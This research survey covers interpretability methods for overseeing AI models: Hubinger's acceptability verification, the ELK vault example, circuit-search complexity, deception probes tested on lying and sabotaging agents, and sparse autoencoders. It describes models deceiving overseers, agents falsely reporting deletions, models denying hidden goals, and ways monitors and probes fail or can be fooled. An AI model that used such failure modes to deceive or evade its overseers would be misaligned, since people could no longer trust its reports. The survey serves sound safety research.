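Hubinger calls the precursor plan "acceptability verification" and states its requirements in terms of three yes-or-no properties of a model $M$. $S(M)$ means that the model is safe in the weak sense of avoiding some catastrophic property, such as deception. $A(M)$ means that the model has the property the overseer is checking for, such as myopia, and $O_A(M)$ means that the overseer believes it does.

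The first condition is that every acceptable model is safe:

$$\forall M,\quad A(M)\rightarrow S(M)$$

A model that plans only one step ahead could still be deceptive if it cooperates with later versions of itself, each of which carries out the next step of a long plan. Such a model would count as myopic, so checking for myopia would not rule out deception, however good the transparency tools were.

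The second condition is that if a model is safe and the overseer judges it acceptable, it really is acceptable:

$$\forall M,\quad S(M)\wedge O_A(M)\rightarrow A(M)$$

An overseer whose tool detects only short searches could pass a scheduling model as myopic even though it plans a month ahead. The model may be harmless, but the overseer is clearly measuring something other than myopia.

A deceptive, far-sighted model that has fooled the overseer automatically satisfies both conditions, because $S(M)$ and $A(M)$ are both false, which makes the "if" part of each condition false. Hubinger left this gap on purpose because he didn't want to depend on an overseer that no model could trick. The plan therefore relies on training never reaching a deceptive model of this kind.

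He adds three conditions to ensure this. Training must start from a safe model. No single training step may lead from a model the overseer approves to a dangerous one, so there must be a buffer of harmless models that the overseer rejects. Within the buffer, every training step must lead away from danger.

Hubinger counts a model as dangerous even when its deception is clumsy enough to detect. Penalizing a clumsy deceiver may train it to hide better. The overseer would then detect deception at first and later stop detecting it, as would also happen if training had fixed the problem. Deception could also become undetectable as models improve, so catching every clumsy attempt early in training doesn't guarantee catching later ones.

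A wide buffer also rules out many harmless models, possibly including the best ones. Hubinger therefore still requires that meeting a good acceptability test reduce performance only slightly, and adds that checking shouldn't make training much harder. He doesn't prove that myopia or any other property meets these requirements.

### What the model knows and what a person would believe

Hubinger notes that worst-case transparency tools for non-deceptive models might also solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report facts that it uses in its predictions but that people can't observe.

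In one example, an AI system controls the machinery of a vault that guards a diamond, and people watch through a camera. The system's predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. The system searches for actions whose forecast looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the forecast video.

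Suppose a plan lets a robber take the diamond while the camera receives a perfect fake picture of it. The predictor correctly forecasts a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so people who saw only the forecast would approve the plan. But the predictor could only get this right by taking the fake picture into account, so information about the tampering must be somewhere in its calculation.

More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for ways to fool people. They would rather get answers from the predictor itself, so they attach a second output to it, called the reporter, and train the reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

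Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator translates what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
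| The robber takes it behind an obvious photograph | Photograph of the diamond | No | No |
| The robber takes it behind a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The first three cases can go into the training data, but the last can't, because people would label it wrongly. It is also the only case in which the two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, give different answers. If people mislabel 10 of 10,000 training cases, training would even favour the simulator, because a perfect simulator matches every label while a perfect translator disagrees with 10.

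Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator with a predictor that uses a Bayes net, a set of linked variables with probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and converts its position into a value of the person's variable. The human simulator ignores the points and passes only the video and the actions to a copy of the person's reasoning. Real networks are much messier, but the aim is a method that never fails, so a single failure in a simple, possible case is enough to reject a method.

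The 2021 report also considers richer training data and penalties meant to favour honest reporters, and finds all of them insufficient. With AI assistance or more time, people can label harder cases correctly, but some cases may always be beyond their reach. Searching for just any mapping from the predictor's variables to a person's does not help either. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outside solutions, warns that such a search may return the human simulator, because the simulator also translates the observations correctly.

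One proposal given an honourable mention in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses two worlds with identical camera images, where the diamond is safe in only one. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. This counts against the simulator, but a reporter might also earn the reward by basing its answers on some irrelevant fact that the camera can't see. Another entry would train the reporter to be "mind-blind", with no internal picture of what the human believes. Its author hadn't fully checked it against the known counterexamples.

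Later formal work supports the original worry by proving that a training strategy that gives feedback only on an agent's behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such a strategy could still work most of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that look at the agent's internals, which leaves room for transparency tools.

But looking inside doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the predictor's activations, using the same human labels. One direction in those activations might track whether the diamond is safe, and another whether a person would think so. Because the two agree on every labelled example, the probe could learn either. The researcher needs another reason to prefer one, such as an understanding of how the predictor computes each.

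### How hard it is to find a circuit

Hubinger gives Rice's theorem as one reason for not testing for deception directly. The theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. It does not apply to a network of fixed size that runs for a fixed number of steps, because an inspector could in principle try every input, but doing so would take too long.

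Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the work grows for inspectors who look for circuits. They took the multi-layer perceptron, the kind of network that also makes up the MLP part of each transformer layer, and treated a circuit as a subset of its neurons. A circuit $C$ is sufficient for an input $x$ if it gives the same output as the whole network $M$ when everything else is removed:

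$$C(x)=M(x)$$

The inspector wants a sufficient circuit with at most $u$ neurons. Running a candidate is a quick way to check it, but finding one may take much longer. A network with 100 neurons contains about 17 trillion different sets of ten. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no method can solve it quickly for every network unless a whole class of hard problems can also be solved quickly, which most computer scientists expect is not the case.

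Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit local if it only has to match the network on known inputs, and global if it has to match on every possible input. Finding a global circuit belongs to an even harder class of problems, since even checking a candidate may mean searching all the inputs for a mismatch. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty, and no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. They found similar barriers for several other searches, including one for a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

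The gap between local explanations, which cover particular inputs, and global ones, which cover all inputs, matters most to an overseer who wants a worst-case guarantee. A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour on an entire test set yet omit the part that checks whether an input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which an explanation passes tests on one dataset but fails outside it.

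Some easier problems can be solved quickly, such as finding a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without. An inspector can start with the whole network and remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. If removing everything would change the output, this takes at most 100 removals in a network of 100 neurons. The circuit just before the change is sufficient, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. But the circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a well-known automated method works much like this, which would explain why it finds interesting circuits that are neither the smallest nor reliable on new inputs.

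Finding neurons that respond to every example in one set and to none in another is also fast. Testing a short list of neurons is fast too. If an inspector suspects that ten particular neurons support a behaviour, there are only 1,023 combinations to try removing. Both tasks are closer to Hubinger's best-case questions, in which the inspector already knows where to look or which examples to use.

Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone can build certain networks with hidden flaws that no efficient inspection will find.

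Inspecting real models may still be feasible. A worst-case result applies to the hardest networks that could exist, and training may produce easier ones. Hubinger's worst-case inspection only has to work on models that normal training would produce. People also solve many NP-complete problems in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues show that inspectors could translate local circuit searches into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist. An overseer also may not need to find the smallest circuit.

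Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing search methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't match the model. Their results also apply to transformers when the inspector searches neuron by neuron. Tools that work with larger units or with features perform a different search, and the proofs don't show how hard it is.

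### Several explanations for one network

Even a successful search may not establish how a network works. Suppose a network receives two bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It could check that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either holds. The two algorithms give the same answer on all four inputs.

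Inspectors try to decide between such explanations by replacing some of the network's activations with those from another input and checking whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. But researchers who tried this on small networks found that more than one algorithm could pass this test perfectly, and that a single algorithm could match several different parts of the same network. Different circuits could also reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations.

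These networks were small enough to search thoroughly. Nobody can do that with a large language model, so it isn't clear how common the ambiguity is at that scale. It may not always matter. Inspectors could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network, in which case two that do this equally well are equally good. They could also set a stricter standard by requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. An overseer should worry when two explanations agree on every input tested so far but give different predictions for an input that nobody can construct.

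## Probes tested on labelled examples

Researchers can test a probe by running it on labelled examples they held back and counting its mistakes, though the probe doesn't explain how the network works. The most relevant of these tests for overseers are on lying and deception.

### Fitting a probe

To build a deception probe, a researcher collects answers from a model, labels each one honest (0) or deceptive (1), and records the activations at a chosen layer, often averaging them over the whole answer to get a single list, $h$. The probe has one weight for each entry in $h$, plus a constant $b$, and its score is

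$$z = w\cdot h + b$$

The usual fitting method, logistic regression, converts the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. Confident wrong answers add the most to this sum. Suppose that $h$ had only two entries and that fitting gave $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. An answer with $h = (1.2, 0.4)$ would score 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, for a probability of about 0.82. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. A simpler method skips the fitting and sets $w$ to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

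Someone then has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A common choice is the score at which 1 per cent of ordinary, harmless answers would trigger it.

Real activations have thousands of entries. For *ObserverBench*, a set of tests for tools whose readings guide a decision, Erramilli (2026) fitted probes with 3,584 weights to 1,000 labelled programs. When a probe has more weights than examples, many different directions can separate the training examples perfectly and still disagree about new ones. Researchers penalize large weights to keep the fit simple, but the penalty can't distinguish a direction that tracks lying from one that tracks something that happened to accompany lying in the training data.

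### What a non-linear probe adds

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and a lie is a mismatch between what a model believes and what it says. Let $a = 1$ if the model believes it deleted a file, and $c = 1$ if it says it did, with both 0 otherwise. Writing each case as $(a, c)$, the lies are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the honest answers are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Under any linear score $w_1a + w_2c + b$, the scores of the two lies sum to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, and so do the scores of the two honest answers, so the lies can't both score higher than both honest answers.

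A probe with a hidden layer can detect a mismatch between what a language model believes and what it says by first computing intermediate values, such as "believes it but doesn't say it", and then combining them. A linear probe is enough if the model already represents the mismatch along a separate direction.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared four probe designs in *Telling FIBS*, from linear probes to a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. In tests for sabotage by large models, the designs came within 0.05 AUROC of one another, except on Kimi K3, where the transformer reached 0.98 and the linear probes 0.89. A good result from a more flexible probe is also harder to interpret, because a powerful enough probe may work out the answer from raw information in the activations even if the model never did.

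### Lies in the laboratory

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several kinds of linear probe on the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The standard training data for such probes are pairs in which the same statement follows an instruction to be honest in one case and an instruction to deceive in the other. The team then tested the probes in different situations, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was the best of these probes at telling deceptive answers from unrelated conversations.

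Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in November 2025, is a broader test. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, written by the four open-weight models under test. An answer counts as a lie only if the model asserts something it believes to be false. The benchmark defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. On most of the datasets, probes trained on instruction pairs did little better than chance at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary answers.

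The hardest dataset consists of replies to hazardous questions, where the model lies by denying knowledge it has shown elsewhere. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's probe for Llama, which reads layer 20, has an AUROC of 0.12 on these replies, so it usually scores the honest ones higher than the lies. A probe trained in the same way at layer 40 reached 0.936, yet at the 1 per cent threshold it caught none of the 139 lies. Both results can be true because AUROC compares the lies only with honest replies in the same dataset, whereas the threshold came from ordinary answers.

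Al Zami and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset at a time. On Llama, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the others. Training on every dataset except the one being tested raised the average on unseen datasets to 0.850. They then tested six detectors with thresholds set to flag 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset, and none caught half the lies on any of the four models.

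### What the probes had picked up

Nearly all the lies about hazardous questions are worded as denials, so a test that checks only whether the reply denies knowledge, without reading activations, gets an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues built one direction by comparing role-played characters who deny what they know with characters who are honest about it. It flagged 88 per cent of the lies, but also 95 per cent of the honest denials.

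To remove the effect of wording, the researchers used only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They made a new direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, inserting the same denials after every question. On the identical replies, this direction scored 0.793, while 97.5 per cent of random directions scored below 0.733.

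A classifier that read only the reply could not tell the lies from the honest denials, so the activations seem to carry some information about what the model knows. The evidence is modest because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, and the topics may account for part of the score. The result also held clearly only on Mistral. It held narrowly on Qwen and did not hold on Gemma, where the researchers had only 34 lies to test.

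Other work has found probes that respond to the circumstances of a lie. For a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), researchers inserted replies that asserted nothing relevant, so none could be more of a lie than another. Probes still separated the cases by the instruction the model had received. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that the directions a probe weighted most heavily in Llama-3.1-8B seemed to encode surface features of its training source. They then restricted the probe to directions that appeared to track deception more abstractly. This closed 78 per cent of the gap to a probe trained on the test setting itself for reports about insider trading, but only 25 per cent for deliberate underperformance.

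Deception probes perform worse in new settings, and reading the wrong layer doesn't explain most of the drop. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on models with 12 and 27 billion parameters scored 0.336 and 0.425 below their in-domain performance, even after researchers chose the best layer for each new setting.

Training probes on more varied data helps. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a Llama-3.3-70B probe trained on every available domain did about as well as the best specialized probes. But many lie-detector probes failed on a dataset that separated what was true from what the user expected to hear. Christiano and colleagues had worried about a similar confusion in their vault example.

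### Newer models and agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on a large set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood that the model should recognize as one. Most of the transcripts are conversations that end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. They then tested the probes on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Some of the agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task along with the user's task.

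After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best text monitors, which read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider when false alarms were held to 1 per cent. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe's detection rate for sabotage steps was then 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of Kimi K3 used as a text monitor. Performance was still improving at about 153,000 training examples.

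This is the strongest evidence so far that a probe trained on staged conversations can work on long agent runs. However, the agents sabotaged their tasks because the researchers told them to. A monitor with access to the agents' reasoning might also have done better, but the researchers left the reasoning out because they expect future models' written reasoning to be less reliable evidence. They also used the test runs to set the 1 per cent thresholds, which a developer couldn't do in advance.

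In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday chores and added pressures, such as a message from someone in authority or a limit on searches. One agent used up its email quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A language model judged each report against the record of what the agent had done, and these judgements were used as labels to train and test probes.

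On runs by Google's Gemini models, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught only 18.9 per cent of the 37 runs with false claims, rising to 56.8 per cent at a 2 per cent rate. Those false-alarm rates apply to single turns, and the runs averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, an honest 16-turn run would have about a 15 per cent chance ($1 - 0.99^{16}$) of setting off at least one alarm at the 1 per cent rate.

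Zhang and colleagues replayed Gemini's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. Such a probe can detect signs of a false report in the text, but it can't detect information that was in Gemini's activations and not in the transcript.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) probed the models that were making the decisions, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They took readings just before each step to predict whether the step needed a tool and how risky the tool call would be. Their predictions of need were more stable across settings than their predictions of risk. The risk labels came from keyword groups, with sending a message counted as high risk and looking something up as low.

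### When lies are rare

Most of these tests contain a far higher proportion of lies than a developer would expect in ordinary use. Suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of deceptive answers, raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest ones, and runs on a model that deceives in 1 answer out of 10,000. In a million answers, the probe would catch 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9 per cent, would be correct.

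With $r$ as the share of deceptive answers caught, $f$ as the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ as the share of answers that are deceptive, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

For half of its alarms to be correct, this probe would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009 per cent, or one honest answer in 11,000. The roughly 300 negative runs in the *AgentDecept* probe test are too few to measure a rate that low.

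Such a probe may still be worth running as a filter, because it leaves about 10,000 answers to review instead of a million. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would keep 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 100 of the false ones, so 45 per cent of the remaining alarms would be true. If the same wording triggers false alarms in both tests, the second removes far fewer of them.

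### Four checks from ObserverBench

Erramilli proposes four checks before anyone claims that an internal safety signal helps. The easiest is whether the model's output is already good enough. In one of his tests, an assistant receives requests such as deleting a file in one workspace when the user has granted access only to another. The model also gives a verdict to allow or block the request. Erramilli compared the probabilities it assigned to the two verdicts and weighted the result by how serious the action was. This gave an average loss of 1.744, where the best possible was 1.740. An activation probe with the same weighting had a loss of 2.155, so the probe wasn't needed in this test.

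A similar comparison weakens a striking result in *Telling FIBS*, where Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes could often tell false denials from true ones in eight models trained to have hidden goals and deny them. The transformer probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 across the eight models, while a baseline that used only each model's own probabilities for admitting or denying that it had lied had a median of 0.913.

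Researchers can also compare a probe with a text classifier trained on the same labels. A model computes its activations from text, so any clue in the text can also show up in the activations. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may simply be using those clues, and its success doesn't show that the internals add information. The probe may still be useful, since it reuses activations the model has already computed and takes far less compute than having a second large model read everything. It may also catch different cases from the text classifier, even if their overall scores match. To show that the internals add information, researchers need examples that can't be classified from the text alone, such as the identical denials in Liars' Bench.

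Another of Erramilli's tests used 1,444 pairs of programs, each with one honest program and one containing a working backdoor. Different monitors scored how suspicious each program was. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, followed by the average number of backdoors that escaped when 1 per cent of programs had one and reviewers could audit 2 per cent.

| What the monitor used | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
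|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, with no verdict requested | 0.979; 2.65 | 0.944; 4.95 | 0.936; 6.60 |
| Activations, with a verdict requested | 0.953; 3.94 | 0.969; 2.18 | 0.977; 1.98 |
| The model's probabilities for ten possible scores | 0.830; 9.15 | 0.913; 4.42 | 0.940; 5.12 |
| Word and character patterns in the text | 0.868; 9.05 | 0.868; 9.05 | 0.868; 9.05 |
| A suspicion score from a basic prompt | 0.786; 11.85 | 0.809; 14.93 | 0.876; 12.22 |

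The activation probes beat the simple text classifier on all three models, although a classifier that was better at reading code might have matched them. The activations came from a model reading the programs, so the results don't show what a backdoor's author was thinking.

The top two rows cover a third check: whether the signal persists when nobody asks the model for a verdict, since asking may create the signal that the probe reads. Without the request, the probe did better on Qwen2.5 but worse on the other two models, where it missed more backdoors than the monitor that used only the model's output probabilities. A developer couldn't use results from one model to choose the best place to probe another, even within the Qwen family.

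Erramilli's last check tests the signal under the policy that will use it, with realistic attack rates and a limited number of audits. On Qwen3.5, the basic prompt had a slightly higher AUROC than the text classifier but let about three more backdoors through. In the workspace test, a probe with an AUROC of 1 still had a loss of 3.334, because it ranked forbidden reading as highly as forbidden deletion. Weighting by severity lowered its AUROC to 0.954 and its loss to 2.155.

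*ObserverBench* is a single-author preprint, and its attackers don't adapt to the monitor. Passing all four checks would show that a probe is useful for a particular task, but Erramilli says it would not by itself establish deception, intent or hidden knowledge.

### What the labels leave out

People can label only what they, or a judge they trust, can recognize. A kind of deception that nobody has identified will be missing from the training data or labelled as honest. Training a model to lie doesn't fully solve this. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that models trained this way may not hold the beliefs they appear to be lying about, in which case their statements are wrongly labelled as lies.

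A probe also works only on text that someone has run through the model, because it reads the activations that the text produces. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a particular cloud provider and deny doing so. With the threshold set to flag 2 per cent of honest answers, their probe caught 94 per cent of the denials when the prompt marked the user as a business customer, but only 2 per cent when it marked the user as being on the free tier. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in the free-tier context. The probe may have read the activations correctly, but an overseer who tested only free-tier conversations would have missed the planted behaviour. Overseers also cannot use a probe to read directly what a model would do with the factors of RSA-2048, because they do not have those factors to put in a prompt.

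Accurate detection also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe has found. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) fitted a series of probes, removing each one's direction from the activations before fitting the next. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in one small model and nearly 100 in larger ones. Accuracy on labelled examples can't show which of these directions, if any, affect the model's answers.

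Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the model's activations. When Al Zami and colleagues pushed Llama's activations along a role-play direction, the rate at which it disclosed an unfavourable fact fell from 0.48 to 0.20. Pushing along the direction of a standard deception probe lowered the rate by only 0.09, too little to rule out chance. They tested only 27 scenarios, with one answer to each. Tatsat and Shater instead set individual features to zero and re-ran their probe. This showed which features the probe relied on, but not whether those features cause the model's tool calls.

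Finally, a probe returns one number at a time. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored every step and saw the score jump when an agent began its side task, but the score didn't identify the task or the reason for it. None of these experiments trained a model against the probe's score, so they can't show whether the score would stay accurate during such training.

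## Features and circuits tested for fidelity to the model

A probe can find only the property its makers labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into thousands or millions of features without using labels. People then try to match these features to concepts. If the features were faithful to the model, an overseer could search them for problems nobody had thought to label and trace how they combine into circuits. But features can look sensible to a reader and still misdescribe the model, so researchers check them against what the model does.

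### Superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so looking at single neurons is an unreliable way to find a concept. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. An activation with 1,000 entries can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles.

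Suppose an activation has two entries and the model represents three features as the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). When only C is active, at strength 1, projecting the activation onto A gives 0.6, even though A is absent. This interference does little harm if the directions are nearly at right angles and few features are active at once.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to mixtures of concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

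### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero. This list is longer than $h$, often four to eight times as long. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a rebuilt activation, $\hat h$. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

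$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

Take the three directions above, with $h$ = (1.25, 1.6) and $\lambda$ = 0.2. The autoencoder could describe this activation in two ways:

| Features used | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1.25 and B at 1.6 | (1.25, 1.6) | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| C at 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.0025 | 0.4 | 0.4025 |

Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that models use few features at a time. When features A and B together rebuild an activation exactly, but feature C alone gives a shorter description, training favors C. If the model was using A and B, the autoencoder would then identify the wrong concept.

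The penalty also distorts feature strengths. C fits best at a strength of 2.03, but the loss is lowest at 1.93, so the autoencoder understates how strongly C is present. Newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest features, where $k$ is commonly between 32 and 150.

The features come without names. A person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and guesses what they have in common.

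### Missing, merged and unstable features

A common measure of fidelity is the share of variance the autoencoder fails to explain:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A share of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a share of 1 means the autoencoder does no better than always outputting $\bar h$. Researchers can also replace $h$ with $\hat h$ as the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions become. An autoencoder can do well on both tests even if its features don't match the model's own.

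Barez and colleagues describe several problems with the features that autoencoders find. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the features may almost never activate. In a larger autoencoder, one feature may split into several. A feature for "bank" might split usefully into features for investment banks and river banks, or less usefully into detectors for particular words.

Features can also merge in a way that hides a concept. A feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of the first feature's direction. Similarly, an overseer who relied on a "deception" feature might miss a kind of deception that had its own feature.

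Features also depend on the random seed used in training. Two autoencoders trained with the same design and data but different seeds often share fewer than half their features, although common and clear ones tend to reappear. When features overlap heavily, several combinations can rebuild the same activation, and the loss does not identify the true one.

In 2026 researchers tried to remove this ambiguity by fine-tuning a language model together with its autoencoder while pushing the feature directions towards right angles with each other. Each activation then has only one description. But the fine-tuning changes the model, so this method can't show which features the original model used.

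### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on the practical usefulness of sparse autoencoders. They tested whether the autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also need little compute, and the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

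In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes that read autoencoder features instead of raw activations. These probes did better than ordinary logistic regression on some datasets but worse on average, and adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. Simpler methods were also about as good as autoencoders at spotting faulty datasets.

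*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong enough baseline. It also warns that low reconstruction error may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness.

These experiments gave the competing probes labelled examples of what they had to detect, a task that suits probes. The results are weaker evidence about whether autoencoders can find something nobody has labelled. Blind audits, in which investigators search a model for an unknown fault, come closer to testing that.

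Papers from 2026 mostly make narrower claims for sparse autoencoders rather than overturning the negative results. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods such as probes when the concept is known, and autoencoders for exploration. But some older statistical methods did about as well at exploration in recent comparisons. Probes may not be reliable either, since *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Google DeepMind didn't abandon autoencoders, and later in 2025 it released a large set of them for its Gemma 3 models.

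### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes an activation but not the calculation that produced it. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input (the MLP is the part of a layer that works on each token separately), so each feature stands for a step in the calculation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

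Researchers can replace all of a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders to make a replacement model. For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how much each contributes to later ones. Suppose a "spider" feature has strength 2 and each unit of strength adds 0.3 to the input of an "eight" feature. The link between them then has a weight of 0.6. If other features add 0.4, "spider" supplies 60 per cent of the total input to "eight".

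These sums work because the researchers fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The graph can therefore show what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens.

The researchers also add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The replacement model then matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right. In a test on an 18-layer model without the corrections, the replacement model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's on only about 50 per cent of prompts.

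Even with the corrections, a graph may be too complicated to explain much. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The method also takes a lot of computing. Training a set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, took about 3,844 hours on H100 chips. The transcoders' size grows roughly with the square of the model's depth, so doubling the depth from 20 layers to 40 makes them about 3.7 times as large, even if the layers stay the same width.

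### Testing a circuit by intervention

A graph of the replacement model is a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by changing the activations that the proposed circuit depends on and watching the output. If $M$ measures the model's preference for an answer, the effect of a change is

$$s = M(\text{original}) - M(\text{changed})$$

Suppose a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", scoring it four points above "6". Researchers then replace the activations they think represent "spider" with those from a prompt about ants. If "8" now scores one point below "6", the effect of the replacement is 4 − (−1) = 5 points. An equally large change to unrelated activations should have a much smaller effect.

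Barez and colleagues suggest checking that removing a feature removes the matching behaviour, that activating it alone produces that behaviour, and that it has no effects unrelated to the concept it supposedly represents. A feature that fails the first check may still matter, because other features in the model may do the same job.

One automated method tests connections by removing them one at a time, which is slow because each removal requires a separate run of the model. A faster method estimates the effects of all the removals from two forward runs and one backward run, but is somewhat less accurate. The results of both methods hold only for the prompts the researchers tried.

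### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another way to read activations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated how a small change to an activation at token $t$ would change the model's final activations at that token and later ones, $t'$. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

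$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the model's usual step for choosing words gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging separates the model's general readiness to say a word from its use of that word in one prompt. While Claude answered the question about the web-spinning animal, "spider" appeared in the lens, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

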